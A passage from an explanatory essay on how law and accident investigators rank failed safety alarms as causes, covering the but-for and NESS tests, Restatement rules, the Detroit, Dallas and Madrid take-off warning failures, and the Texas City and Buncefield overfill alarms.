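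This is a good objection to letting policy decide every question of causation, but it is less persuasive for the car, where neither failure clearly acted before the other. Wright later reached the opposite conclusion about the same facts, which suggests that the facts do not settle the matter.

### A belt he would not have worn and a signal nobody would have seen

The disagreement matters in practice when someone would not have used a missing safeguard. In *McWilliams v Sir William Arrol and Co Ltd* (1962), a steel erector fell seventy feet to his death from a lattice tower. His employer had not provided a safety belt, but the trial judge found that he would not have worn one. The House of Lords rejected the claim because the claimant had to prove both that the employer had breached its duty and that the missing belt caused the death. In *Wigley v British Vinegars Ltd* (1964), Viscount Kilmuir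 similarly required an injured person to prove that a safety measure would have worked and that they would have used it. For a monitor, this means showing that the alarm would have sounded and would have led to the needed response.

The but-for test leads to the same result as the House of Lords reached. Wright's 2025 argument seems to lead to the opposite result, that the employer's failure was a cause of the man's death, because the lack of a belt had already removed any chance of a belt stopping his fall by the time he would have reached for one.

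Wright could still excuse the employer without changing that causal finding. *Causation (Contribution) and the 'No Worse Off' Limitation on Liability* (Wright 2022) defends a separate limit on liability for a defendant who left the claimant no worse off. Wright explained in 2001 that courts generally apply such a limit when the injury would have happened anyway through independent conditions that were nobody's legal wrong. They do not apply it when the other condition was also a wrong. The steel erector's unwillingness to wear a belt was probably not a wrong by anyone else, so his employer might escape liability. The limit would not protect the rental company, because Green's failure to brake was negligent.

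English law may have a similar exception. In an email exchange with Wright, reported in *Blaming the Scots for the common law's factual causation follies* (2011), the legal scholar Sandy Steel wrote that a claimant normally has to show either that the breach made them worse off or that, if the loss would have happened anyway, it would have happened through another legal wrong. Under this rule, a court would treat the steel erector and Adams differently without having to decide which failure came first.

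Another difference is that Green had a pedal and, by the company's account, did not press it, whereas the steel erector had no belt available, so the judge had to infer whether he would have used one. When an alarm fails to sound, investigators must likewise infer how people would have responded to it.

In *Rouleau v. Blotner* (1931), a New Hampshire case, a driver allegedly turned in front of an oncoming car without signalling. The other driver was not looking and would not have seen a signal, so the court held that the missing signal was not a cause. Wright cited the case in 2001 to support his rule about the order of operation, but it fits the rule poorly. A driver has to give a signal before anyone can see it, so under the rule the missing signal should come first and be the cause. The rule matches the court's decision only if looking at the road counts as the first step.

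The but-for test more easily explains why the missing signal did not matter. Whether it also clears the inattentive driver depends on what else that driver would have seen by watching the road. If the driver would have seen the other car turning in time to stop, the inattention was a cause by itself. This is like the case of the driver who could have steered around the pedestrian, because each driver could have avoided the accident without the missing safeguard.

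### The Restatement rules

American courts often consult the Restatements of the Law, summaries written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. Section 26 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts adopts the but-for test for factual cause. Section 27, reprinted by the open casebook publisher H2O, covers multiple sufficient causes. If several acts occur and each would have been a but-for cause of the harm at the same time without the others, each counts as a factual cause. Section 29 limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful.

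Section 27 was designed for cases like the two fires, where either fire would have been a but-for cause of the house burning down if it had been the only one. The car seems to fit the same pattern. If Green had pressed the pedal, the bad brakes would have been a but-for cause of the collision, and if the brakes had been good, Green's failure to press the pedal would have been one. Section 27 would then make both failures causes. But it refers to "acts", and courts are more lenient about omissions.

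Section 29 is a separate test that limits liability to harms from the dangers that made the conduct wrongful. Suppose a company rents out a car with bad brakes that it should have kept in its garage, and a tree falls on the car while it is parked. Renting it out passes the but-for test, because the damage would not have happened if the car had stayed in the garage. But section 29 excludes liability, because a falling tree is not one of the dangers of bad brakes. It would not exclude liability if the car failed to stop and hit a pedestrian, because that is one of those dangers.

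The torts scholar Jane Stapleton says that American courts had long treated historical connection and where liability should end as separate questions. Commonwealth courts have found it harder to separate them, and she criticises Australian judges for relying on "common sense" causation.

### A dead alarm and an operator who would have ignored it

Suppose the fuel tank's only alarm is broken. The operator stayed at the desk through each of the last twenty alarms and would have done so again. Nobody notices the rising level, and the tank overflows. The rules conflict on whether the broken alarm was a cause.

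| Rule | Was the dead alarm a cause? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test (section 26) | No | The operator would have ignored a working alarm |
| NESS test with no order of priority | Yes | With the pump running and nobody checking the level, a dead alarm was enough for an overflow |
| Wright's 2001 view | No | Nobody would have acted on the alarm |
| Wright's 2025 view | Yes | The alarm failed before the operator had anything to ignore |
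| David Fischer's approach | The facts do not decide | The court has to consider policy |
| Section 27 | Possibly | It depends on whether "acts" includes omissions and conduct that a court can only predict |

Under Wright's 2025 view, a monitor that had already failed when the emergency began will almost always count as a cause. Investigators therefore don't have to predict how the operator would have responded. But the answer is the same for an attentive operator and for one who ignores every alarm, so an engineer cannot use it to determine whether a new alarm would have prevented the overflow.

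Wright's 2001 view is also harder to apply to alarms than to brakes. Brakes work only after the driver presses the pedal, but an alarm sounds before the operator responds. As with the missing turn signal, this order seems to make the alarm's failure a cause. The "no" in the table instead follows from his statement that a missing safeguard has no effect when nobody would have used it.

As with the earlier tank alarms, the operator's reasons matter. If the previous twenty alarms were false because of poor maintenance, the operator may have learned to stay at the desk. Fitting a new alarm that morning would not have prevented the overflow, but years of proper maintenance might have. A more noticeable warning can also change what a person pays attention to. In a hypothetical case that David Fischer described in 2006, a painter threw away a spray can without reading its label, and the can exploded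 in burning rubbish. The label was conspicuous and warned about fumes, but not about fire. Most people who considered the case gave priority to the missing warning. Enno Fischer suggests this is reasonable, because the painter might have noticed a prominent warning about explosions.

Even the but-for answer can depend on how the investigator imagines the plant correcting its mistake. If the plant could have replaced the alarm before the delivery, the operator would have ignored the working alarm and the tank would still have overflowed. But if the plant had no spare alarm and a rule prohibited filling the tank without a working one, it should have refused the delivery. That would have prevented the overflow, however careless the operator was. Section 29 would not exclude liability, because the rule existed to prevent an unnoticed overflow. The same could be true of Saunders System. If a proper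 inspection had found bad brakes and the company had no other car to rent, Green would not have been driving across the crossing.

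## Three take-off crashes in which the configuration warning was silent

Flaps on the back edge of an airliner's wings and slats on the front edge extend to give extra lift at low speed. The pilots extend them before take-off and confirm the setting with a checklist. As a backup, a configuration warning should sound if the pilots push the throttles forward on the runway without the correct setting. In Detroit in 1987, Dallas in 1988 and Madrid in 2008, the crew began the take-off without the correct setting, the checklist did not catch the mistake, and the warning stayed silent. The official findings describe almost the same sequence each time but rank the silent warning differently.

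### Detroit, 1987

Northwest Airlines flight 255, a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 bound for Phoenix, crashed seconds after taking off on 16 August 1987. The crash killed two people on the ground and 154 of the 155 people on board. The only survivor was a four-year-old girl.

Flaps were the first item on the taxi checklist. The captain was supposed to call for the checklist, and the first officer was supposed to ask about it if he didn't. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988) concluded from the cockpit recording that neither did. At about the time the first officer would normally have extended the flaps, a late change of runway meant he had to listen to a new airport bulletin and check that the aircraft was not too heavy for the shorter runway. Then the captain missed a turn. The Board thought that by then both men believed they had already done the checklist.

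While the airline was moving the flaps item from the before-take-off checklist to the taxi checklist, it kept the item on both for a while. In December 1986, eight months before the crash, it removed the item from the before-take-off checklist, where it would have given the crew another reminder.

Investigators used the stall alarms to work out why the take-off warning was silent. The aircraft had two stall alarms, which produced an echo when both sounded. The recording had no echo, and sound analysis showed that only the first officer's alarm had gone off. The captain's alarm shared a power supply with the take-off warning, so that supply must have been dead. The warning unit had not recorded an internal fault and the aircraft's electrical system was live, so the power was probably interrupted at a single circuit breaker.

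The Board could not establish why. Someone might have pulled the breaker, perhaps to silence a nuisance alarm. It might have tripped without anyone noticing, since the first officer spent no more than two seconds checking the breaker panels. Or it might have looked closed but failed to conduct because of dirt or a film on its contacts. The warning had worked about two hours earlier, when the aircraft landed at Saginaw.

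The cockpit had a light to show that the warning unit had failed, but it responded only to faults inside the unit. It stayed off if the unit lost power, so it could not alert the pilots to this fault. A training manager at the airline testified that he would have expected some indication of a failure.

### Dallas, 1988

Delta Air Lines flight 1141, a Boeing 727 with 108 people on board, crashed just after take-off on 31 August 1988, killing 14 people. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that the pilots broke federal regulations by chatting with a flight attendant for 13 minutes shortly before take-off.

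The end of the wait was hurried. About a minute and a half after the aircraft became fourth in line, the controller moved it to the front of the queue, and clearance for take-off followed 39 seconds later. Unlike the Detroit crew, these pilots did go through the flaps item on their checklist, but the first officer gave the answer for correctly set flaps while the flaps were still up. A checklist that relies on a spoken answer can fail even when the crew reads every item.

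The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1989) says the surviving pilots told investigators they had heard no warning during the take-off roll. The best available clue to the silence comes from an online encyclopedia article, *Delta Air Lines Flight 1141*, which says the switch that operated the warning had been modified, on Boeing's instructions, to stop nuisance alarms during taxiing. That would explain the silence only if the modified switch also failed to respond at take-off power, so the modification is only a possible cause.

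### Madrid, 2008

Spanair flight 5022 was the same model of aircraft as the one at Detroit. It crashed at Madrid-Barajas on 20 August 2008, killing 154 of the 172 people on board. Spain's accident investigation commission found four separate points at which the crew could have caught the mistake. In CIAIAC's *Accident involving a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (MD-82) aircraft, registration EC-HFP* (2011), these are:

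- the step in the "After Start" checklist at which the crew should have moved the flap lever;
- the cross-check of the lever and the indicator lights in the same checklist;
- the flaps item in the take-off briefing, which the crew omitted;
- the final visual check, in which nobody verified the actual position on the instruments.

The pilots had already taxied out once that afternoon and turned back because an outside air temperature probe was reading far too high. The reading was 56°C when the aircraft began to taxi and rose to 104°C. The pilots set out again after an hour's delay, according to Lacagnina's (2012) summary for the Flight Safety Foundation.

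The fault that heated the probe may also have silenced the warning. Defense Daily, a trade publication, explained that a single relay, R2-5, switches off the configuration warning and switches on the probe's heater when the aircraft takes off. If the relay sticks in its in-flight position while the aircraft is on the ground, the probe heats up and the warning stops working. The crew and mechanics would then have been dealing with the harmless effect of a fault that had also disabled the warning. Investigators had the recovered relay examined three times between 2009 and 2011, but CIAIAC concluded that the reason the warning didn't sound "could not be reliably established."

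An incident at Lanzarote in June 2007 had involved a related fault. According to CIAIAC's report, an open circuit breaker had left an MD-83 in flight mode since a maintenance check the previous night. The crew took off with the flaps and slats retracted and heard no warning, but the aircraft kept flying and was not damaged.

### What the official findings say

| | Detroit, 1987 | Dallas, 1988 | Madrid, 2008 |
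|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 156 | 14 | 154 |
| How the checklist failed | The crew never ran the taxi checklist | The crew answered the flaps item without setting the flaps | The crew missed the flaps at four points |
| Why the warning was silent | No power at a circuit breaker, for an unknown reason | Not fully explained; possibly a modified switch | Unknown; possibly a stuck relay |
| Rank of the silent warning | Contributing factor | Second part of the probable cause | Part of the stated cause, and also a contributing factor |

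The NTSB gave the probable cause of the Detroit crash as "the flightcrew's failure to use the taxi checklist" to make sure that the flaps and slats were out. It listed "the absence of electrical power" to the warning system separately, as a contributing factor. Sixteen months later, the NTSB divided the probable cause of the Dallas crash into two numbered parts: the captain's and first officer's "inadequate cockpit discipline" and "the failure of the takeoff configuration warning system to alert the crew".

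CIAIAC treated the silent warning as both a cause and a contributing factor. It found that the crew lost control in a stall because the flaps and slats were not extended, after a series of mistakes, "along with the absence of the improper takeoff configuration warning." It also listed that absence first among the contributing factors. Anyone who quotes only one of these passages can therefore cite the report for either classification. *Revisión Independiente* (2012), from the professional college of Spanish airline pilots (COPAC), disputed the report more generally, arguing that parts of it led readers to misinterpret its conclusions.

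### The rules behind the rankings

Congress requires the NTSB to establish the cause or probable cause of an accident, but the law does not define "probable cause" or explain how it differs from a contributing factor. The Board's members vote on the wording, and they adopted the Dallas finding by 4 to 1 (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1989). That finding listed Delta's shortcomings as contributing factors, but *Delta Air Lines Flight 1141* quotes an alternative wording that would have made the failure of its management "also causal".

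That list may help to explain why the Board moved the warning's failure from a contributing factor in 1988 to a cause in 1989. At Dallas, the contributing factors were that Delta had been slow to change its procedures and training after a merger, and that the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had not made Delta correct known problems. Both were far removed from the events on the runway, so "contributing" seems to have meant "further back". The word seems to have meant "less important" at Detroit, where the only contributing factor occurred on the flight itself. The Board did not explain the change. It faced a similar choice in its 2026 finding on a helicopter that was not broadcasting its position.

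CIAIAC could not explain why the warning was silent at Madrid, but it still counted the silence as part of the cause. So a lack of information about the fault does not explain why the silence was ranked lower at Detroit either.

Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which sets the international rules for accident investigation, defines both causes and contributing factors. Causes are the actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to the accident. Contributing factors are those whose absence would have made the accident less likely or its consequences less severe. Only the second definition contains a test, and that test is weaker than the but-for test because a factor needs only to have made the accident more likely.

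Anything that passes the but-for test therefore also counts as a contributing factor. Investigators can't use "led to" to decide which of these factors are also causes. CIAIAC's double listing fits both definitions, though it looks like an oversight.

The Australian method avoids the problem by not ranking the factors that contributed. Michael Walker and Kym Bills described it in the ATSB's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008). The ATSB puts each possible factor through up to three tests:

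1. Existence: was the factor really present?
2. Influence: would the accident, or another contributing factor, probably not have occurred without it?
3. Importance: if the factor had no proven influence, does it still matter enough for safety to report?

A factor that passes the tests of existence and influence is classed as contributing, which is the highest category. Bills (2007) described the bureau's 66 per cent threshold as part of an effort to make investigations more rigorous and consistent. After the Lockhart River crash, Australia's aviation regulator objected to both the model and the standard of proof. AeroSafety World (2008) reported that two independent assessments found most of this criticism unwarranted.

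At Detroit, the warning's failure easily passes the test of existence, because the recording contains no take-off warning. None of the possible reasons for the failure passes, because the NTSB could not choose between a pulled breaker, a tripped breaker and dirty contacts. If the three were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 33 per cent, half of what the ATSB requires. An ATSB report could therefore have listed the failure as contributing without listing any of the reasons for it. Whether the failure passes the test of influence depends on what the crew would have done if the warning had sounded.

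### The last chance to stay on the ground

Once the checklist has failed, the configuration warning is the last protection that can keep the aircraft on the ground. If the crew would have responded to the warning, either protection would have been enough by itself. Both failures then pass the but-for test, as the two dead tank alarms do when the operator is attentive. The crews of these three flights had no configuration warning, whereas one alarm did sound at the Texas City refinery.

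The evidence that a crew would have responded is strongest for Detroit. Northwest pilots testified that the warning sometimes sounded on the runway because the trim, which balances the aircraft, was set slightly wrong. The crew then had to abandon the take-off, leave the runway and look for the problem. The warning was also harder to dismiss than an unexplained bell because it identified the problem. An off-duty first officer had heard it announce "flaps, flaps" after the landing at Saginaw.

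The crew would also have had time to act on a warning. Engine power began to rise about 25 seconds before the first officer called 100 knots, and about 37 seconds before he called for the captain to raise the nose. A warning near the start of that period would have come while the aircraft was still slow enough to stop easily. The Los Angeles Times' *Poor Pilot Procedure Ruled Cause of Crash Fatal to 156* reported that the Board acknowledged the alarm might have averted the accident. The ATSB's "probably" is stronger than "might", but the pilots' testimony and the timings together seem enough to support it.

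There is less direct evidence about the other two crews. Both were about to take off in aircraft they wrongly believed were ready, and neither had a reason to welcome or doubt a warning. The main doubt comes from Madrid, where the crew did not recognise the stall warnings after take-off. But a stall warning does not identify the flaps as the problem, and the crew had only seconds to interpret it.

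Like the upper alarm on the fuel tank, the stall warnings came when little time was left, but better flying might still have saved the aircraft. The NTSB calculated that the Detroit aircraft would have cleared the first obstacle, a light pole, by about 80 feet if the captain had held the nose slightly lower. At Dallas, the captain waited nearly 20 seconds after the stall warning began before applying full power, and he later told investigators that he should have applied it much sooner. The undamaged flight from Lanzarote also shows that retracted flaps and a silent warning do not always lead to a crash. How the pilots flew after take-off therefore passes the but-for test too, at least for Detroit.

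At Detroit, the failed warning removed a chance to stop the take-off, and it probably also made the crew misunderstand the emergency that followed and fly worse as a result. The captain would have expected a warning if the flaps were up, so hearing none would have strengthened his belief that they were out. When the stall alarms began, he probably thought he had flown into windshear, a sudden change in the wind, which other pilots had reported near the airport. The airline's procedure for a stall after take-off included setting the flaps to 15 degrees, but its windshear procedure did not include changing them.

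The but-for test treats the checklist and the warning as separate protections, but they may not have been. If the R2-5 relay was stuck at Madrid, it silenced the warning and also produced the temperature reading that led the crew to return for repairs. CIAIAC listed the crew's poor handling of unscheduled interruptions as its other contributing factor. The relay could then have helped to disrupt the checklist too, which would make this a common-cause failure.

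At Detroit, the crew's casual use of checklists may have contributed to both failures. It could explain why they missed the flaps and, if the breaker had tripped before departure, why the first officer missed it in a two-second inspection. Neither link is proven, but they weaken the idea that the two failures coincided only by bad luck.

### Should a backup rank below the crew's duty?

The NTSB said it concentrated on the Detroit crew because the warning system alerts pilots to a fault that already exists, and pilots have a duty to configure the aircraft and make sure they have done so correctly. On this view, a backup should never outrank the primary duty, because the backup is needed only after someone has neglected that duty. Aviation Lessons Unlearned's *Aircraft Accidents and Lessons Unlearned LIII*, a blog post, goes further. It calls the unused checklist the sole probable cause and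 the electrical failure a coincidence, and asks whether the silent warning should have been only a finding.

If official findings treat a silent alarm as equal to a missed checklist, pilots may also feel more entitled to rely on the alarm. At the NTSB's hearing, a professor of management sciences described "primary backup inversion", in which people come to treat a reliable alarm as their main protection and their own vigilance as the backup. He gave the example of the alert that sounds when an aircraft nears its assigned altitude. Pilots are supposed to call out "a thousand to go" before the alert sounds, but researchers saw pilots wait for the alert and then make the call.

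Some Northwest crews were already using the warning as a check. They briefly advanced a throttle while taxiing, and if no warning sounded, they assumed that the aircraft was ready. This checked the trim setting as long as the warning was working, but if the warning had failed, the crew would hear nothing even when the trim was set wrong. The Board found no sign that the crew of flight 255 had relied on the warning instead of the checklist.

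The reply is that a take-off warning exists for exactly this case. Manufacturers fit it because competent pilots sometimes forget the flaps, so a pilot who forgets them cannot be a reason for discounting its failure. The professor's own account of safety supports this. He described six lines of defence against human error:

1. the vigilance of the person doing the task;
2. another crew member;
3. cockpit displays;
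4. warning devices;
5. people outside the cockpit, such as controllers;
6. machines that correct the error themselves.

If the failure of the fourth line of defense could never count as a cause because the first had already failed, then no failure after the first could count as one, and accidents would always be attributed only to whoever made the original mistake.

The inversion argument also works against ranking the backup lower as a cause. If pilots depend on an alarm, its failure is more likely to change the outcome. Their dependence is a good reason to train them differently, but it does not make the alarm's failure less of a cause.

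Putting the crew's duty first is better understood as a judgement about what ought to happen. Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking by normality, described earlier, lets such judgements affect how much weight a cause gets. But normality does not clearly favour the crew here, because a take-off warning is supposed to have power just as a crew is supposed to run its checklist. Of the three findings, the two-part cause for Dallas fits the but-for test best, because it treats the two failures on the runway, the crew's and the warning's, as equal causes.

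The ranking also affects reputations, even though investigators do not assign blame. The pilots' union complained that the Board had given too little weight to the failed warning at Detroit, and its representative said there was "a gremlin" in the aircraft. McDonnell Douglas disputed the union's claim that the flap and alarm systems might have inherent problems. Each had an obvious interest in which cause was emphasized. In November 1988, the Los Angeles Times article *FAA Seeks Takeoff Alarm Lights for Commercial Jets* described the official finding as blaming the crew. An article from the Board's side in a Flight Safety Foundation (1989) bulletin agreed that Detroit was a human error accident, but questioned whether that explanation was enough to prevent another one.

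Three of the NTSB's eight recommendations after the Detroit crash concerned the configuration warning or its power supply. The NTSB asked the FAA to investigate the reliability of circuit breakers, to write guidelines for the design of warning systems, and to make the failure light on this type of aircraft come on when the warning unit lost power. Later that year, the FAA proposed a clearly visible cockpit light for take-off alarms, at an estimated cost of $1,050 per aircraft.

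A light that indicates lost power would reveal the fault at Detroit but perhaps not the one suspected at Madrid. The warning is supposed to be off during flight, so a monitoring device might not detect a relay stuck in its in-flight position. Testing the warning before every flight would catch both faults if they were already present. Some airlines adopted such a test after Detroit. The NTSB supported it but pointed out that it would not reveal a failure that occurred between the test and take-off.

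## High-level alarms that did not sound at Texas City and Buncefield

In 2005, a distillation tower at a Texas refinery and a petrol tank at an English depot overflowed, and the escaping fuel exploded. Each vessel had a backup switch, separate from its main level gauge, that should have raised an alarm when the liquid rose too high, but neither switch worked. No alarm sounded at the depot, while at the refinery another alarm sounded ten hours before the explosion and the operators carried on filling.

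### The tower at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, BP was restarting part of its Texas City refinery after a month of maintenance. The restart included filling the raffinate splitter, a 170-foot tower that separates hydrocarbons into lighter and heavier liquids. The start-up procedure called for about 6.5 feet of liquid at the bottom.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes how the crew was supposed to know the liquid level. A transmitter measured it over a five-foot span within the bottom nine feet and sent the control room a reading as a percentage of that span. This reading set off an alarm at 72 per cent, or 7.6 feet. A hard-wired backup switch, independent of the transmitter, should have set off another at 7.9 feet, or about 78 per cent. The sight glass for checking the level by eye had been too dirty to read for years. No instrument could measure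 a level above nine feet.

The crew began pumping liquid into the tower at 2:15 a.m., and the alarm set at 72 per cent sounded at 3:09. The backup switch did not sound its alarm because worn, misaligned parts had jammed it. The night operator stopped pumping when the level reading was 99 per cent and left before his shift ended.

The day operator resumed filling the tower at 9:51 a.m. He kept the outlet valve closed, partly because he believed he had been told not to send the heavy liquid to storage. For about three hours, liquid went in and almost none came out, while a furnace heated the tower's contents. The level reading fell while the tower was filling.

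| Time | Reading | Level implied by the reading | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of night filling | 99% | 8.95 ft | 13.3 ft |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8 ft | 140 ft |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

The transmitter worked by buoyancy, so once liquid covered it completely, its reading depended on the liquid's density rather than the level. Nobody had calibrated it for the density of this liquid at operating temperatures. Hot liquid is less dense, which would explain why the reading fell. The operator had seen the level drop during earlier start-ups as the tower warmed, so the false reading looked normal to him.

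At 1:14 p.m., liquid spilled into the pipe at the top of the tower. The pressure opened three relief valves, which sent the liquid to a blowdown drum, a collecting vessel with a stack open to the air. The liquid shot out of the stack, and the vapour exploded at 1:20. The explosion killed 15 contract workers in and around trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum, and it injured another 180 people.

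### What the backup switch would have added

A working switch would have sounded when the liquid was less than four inches above the 72 per cent alarm level, probably within minutes of that alarm. The night operator heard the 72 per cent alarm and kept pumping until the reading was well above both alarm points.

During start-ups at Texas City, crews habitually let the liquid in the tower rise past the 72 per cent alarm. They worried more about too little liquid than too much, because losing the flow to the furnace could damage it and halt the start-up. The CSB found that in the 19 start-ups between April 2000 and the accident, the level passed 72 per cent 65 times, and crews worked for more than 50 hours in total with the alarm active. In 15 of those start-ups, the liquid rose above the level transmitter's range.

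These figures concern only the 72 per cent alarm, but they suggest why a second one would have made little difference. The night operator apparently knew the level was high and wanted it high. This is the first of the four patterns described at the start, in which the failed monitor would have repeated a warning that people were already ignoring.

The day operator would not have heard the backup alarm start either, because it would have gone off during the night. When he arrived, the 72 per cent alarm was still active, but someone had already acknowledged it. The backup alarm would presumably have been active and acknowledged too.

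### Could the switch have exposed the false reading?

The day operator could still have learned from an alarm that was already active, because the backup switch did not rely on the instrument that gave him the wrong level reading. The CSB found that the lack of a backup alarm reinforced his trust in that reading, so he concluded that the level really had fallen as liquid moved into other equipment. An active alarm would have removed that reassurance, and he might have compared how much liquid had gone into the tower with how much had come out.

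The backup alarm and the transmitter would have been consistent with each other for most of the day. An active alarm would have meant that the level was above about 78 per cent, and the transmitter's false reading also stayed above 78 per cent until about 1:04 p.m., ten minutes before the overflow. The alarm's switch could show that the liquid had passed 7.9 feet, but not whether it had reached 8 feet or 140 feet.

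A contradiction at 1:04 would probably have come too late. The operator had already opened the outlet valve, and more liquid was leaving the tower than entering it, but the level kept rising because the liquid was expanding as it heated. The hot liquid leaving the tower also warmed the incoming feed through a heat exchanger. Shutting off the furnace and the feed immediately might have helped, but it is uncertain whether that would have prevented the overflow.

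The crew had a better chance to notice a contradiction during the night, when the reading was at 99 per cent. The backup alarm should have been active at that level, so its silence meant that one of the instruments was wrong. But the operators did not know the level that was supposed to trigger the alarm, which BP had left out of the procedure and the training materials.

The switch matters more if the investigator asks what would have happened had BP found the fault before the start-up. The procedure required a test of every alarm. Technicians began these tests on 22 March, but a supervisor stopped them because there was no time, then initialled the form to say the checks were complete. If they had found the jammed switch and BP had delayed the start-up to repair it, the explosion would not have happened that day. But supervisors already knew the transmitter needed repair and had postponed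 that work until after the start-up, so they would probably have postponed repairing the switch too.

On this evidence, a working switch would probably not have prevented the explosion, so its failure does not meet the ATSB's standard for a contributing factor. It could meet the looser standard in the international aviation rules, because removing the operator's false reassurance would have made the accident at least slightly less likely.

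### What the CSB and BP concluded

The CSB concluded that several of the unit's instruments had failed, probably because of poor maintenance and testing, and that these failures contributed to the accident. This finding covers the transmitter, the sight glass and the high-level switch together, so it does not show what the switch alone would have achieved. The CSB did assess some other faults individually. For example, it judged that a failed low-level switch on the tower played no part in causing the accident.

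BP put more emphasis on its personnel. According to the CSB, BP's *Fatal Accident Investigation Report* (2005) stressed that following the procedures would have prevented the explosion. This is probably correct under the but-for test, because the procedure required automatic control of the outlet valve to hold the level at 50 per cent, which would have sent the excess liquid to storage.

The CSB agreed that the operators' errors were immediate causes, but it objected that managers had tolerated the same departures from the procedure for years. Managers let crews mark steps "not applicable" and certified the procedures every year even though practice had changed. Filling past the alarm was usual but against the rules, so under Halpern and Hitchcock's account its weight as a cause depends on whether the investigator takes "normal" to mean usual or permitted. BP did not blame only the crew.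 It acknowledged in its interim report that the refinery had missed chances in 1995 and 2002 to connect the tower's relief valves to a flare, which burns off escaping vapour.

### The silent alarm on the blowdown drum

The blowdown drum had its own high-level alarm, which failed because its float was damaged. It would have given the crew new information, because they did not know liquid was leaving the tower through the relief valves. When the pressure jumped at 1:14, the day operator announced over the radio that the drum alarm had not sounded. The crew again blamed the pressure on trapped gas or a lack of cooled liquid returning to the tower.

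The CSB found that the drum alarm's failure did not contribute to the release, but that a working alarm might have led the crew to sound the emergency alarm and some people nearby to leave. Liquid reached the drum a little over five minutes before the explosion, so any warning would have been shorter than that, and nobody can know how many people in the trailers would have got far enough away. But the operator was checking the drum alarm and drawing conclusions from its silence, which is good evidence that he would have responded to it. The drum alarm's failure is therefore more likely than that of the tower's backup switch to have affected the number of deaths, although a working drum alarm could not have prevented the overflow.

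### A stuck gauge and a dead switch at Buncefield

The Buncefield depot, north-west of London, supplied fuel to the city and to south-east England. On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began delivering petrol to the depot's Tank 912, which could hold six million litres. *Buncefield* is the official account of what followed. It comes from the COMAH Competent Authority, the two public bodies that jointly regulated major industrial hazards in England and Wales.

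An automatic gauge displayed Tank 912's level in the control room and operated three alarms. An independent switch, set above those alarm levels, was supposed to sound a final alarm and automatically close the valves on the incoming pipelines. At 3:05 a.m. the gauge stuck at a reading below all three alarm levels, so none of its alarms could sound. The supervisors relied on alarms to tell them when a tank was nearly full, and the display for Tank 912 was behind several others on their only screen.

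The independent switch failed too. Petrol began spilling from vents in the tank roof at 5:37, and more than 250,000 litres had escaped when the vapour exploded just after 6:01. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody. It happened early on a Sunday, when the neighbouring industrial estate was relatively quiet.

The switch was supposed to operate when the tank's floating lid lifted a weight, which raised a magnet. An external lever let technicians test the circuit without filling the tank. The lever was horizontal in normal use, and raising it simulated a full tank. Lowering it was useful only on switches that detected low levels, and on Tank 912 a lowered lever disabled the switch.

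A padlock was meant to keep the lever horizontal. The COMAH Competent Authority found that the manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had not explained this to the contractor, Motherwell Control Systems. Motherwell's staff apparently thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering, so they installed the switch without it in July 2004. After periodic tests, technicians left the lever lowered or free to fall. The switch could therefore pass a test and then be disabled as soon as the technician let go of the lever.

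### Why the but-for answer changes

To apply the but-for test to Buncefield, an investigator considers what would have happened if the switch had worked while the gauge remained stuck. The switch would have caused the pipeline valves to close even if no supervisor had been watching. The investigator therefore avoids the main difficulty at Texas City, which is predicting how a person would have responded.

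The remaining doubt is whether the valves would have closed in time if the switch had worked. The doubt arises because the emergency stop button on the control-room screen, which several supervisors believed would close the tank's valves, had never been connected. But there is no comparable evidence against the automatic shutdown, so the failure of the switch very probably passes the but-for test.

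The stuck gauge probably passes the but-for test too, although this depends more on the supervisors. When storage was short, they sometimes let a tank fill past the gauge's highest alarm. They also had no direct control over this pipeline, so to stop it in an emergency they would have had to telephone another terminal or get someone to activate a call point on a neighbouring site. The COMAH Competent Authority names the failure of both the gauge and the switch as the immediate cause. That fits the but-for test, because either device would probably have prevented the overflow if it had worked.

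The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and they did not always record the fault. One supervisor asked for a backup switch because the gauge was becoming unreliable. As the gauge became less reliable, the depot depended more on a switch that technicians often left disabled. The two devices had separate sensors, but the same contractor worked on both, and the site's managers did not examine how unreliable the two were together.

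The criminal penalties are weak evidence of how much each device contributed to the explosion. In 2010, a court fined the depot's operator, Hertfordshire Oil Storage, £1 million for failing to take the measures necessary to prevent major accidents. Motherwell, which had installed the switch without its padlock, was fined £1,000 for failing to ensure the safety of people outside its employment. Both offences concern safety duties, and a court can convict for either without deciding how much the gauge and the switch each contributed.

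### Why both switches needed repair

If the transmitter at Texas City had stuck at 60 per cent during the night, the 72 per cent alarm would not have sounded. The tower's only remaining high-level alarm would have depended on the jammed switch, just as Buncefield's depended on its independent switch. The switch at Texas City therefore needed repair, even though a working one would probably not have changed what happened on 23 March.

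The two repairs would have given different protection. At Buncefield, a padlock would have kept the switch working, and TAV later added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below horizontal. At Texas City, a new switch at 7.9 feet would have protected against a stuck transmitter, but not against a crew that routinely filled the tower past that point. An alarm set well above the usual filling level would have given the crew new information, and an automatic cut-off would have worked without their response.

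The Texas City tower had no automatic cut-off, although the CSB notes that British regulators had recommended such cut-offs after a distillation tower overfilled at Milford Haven in 1994 and caused an explosion. After Buncefield, the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007) made nine recommendations for better systems to keep fuel in its tanks. Process Engineering's *Buncefield board demands major safety changes* quotes the board's demand that every system automatically stop the supply to a dangerously full tank, by means "fully independent of the tank gauging system".

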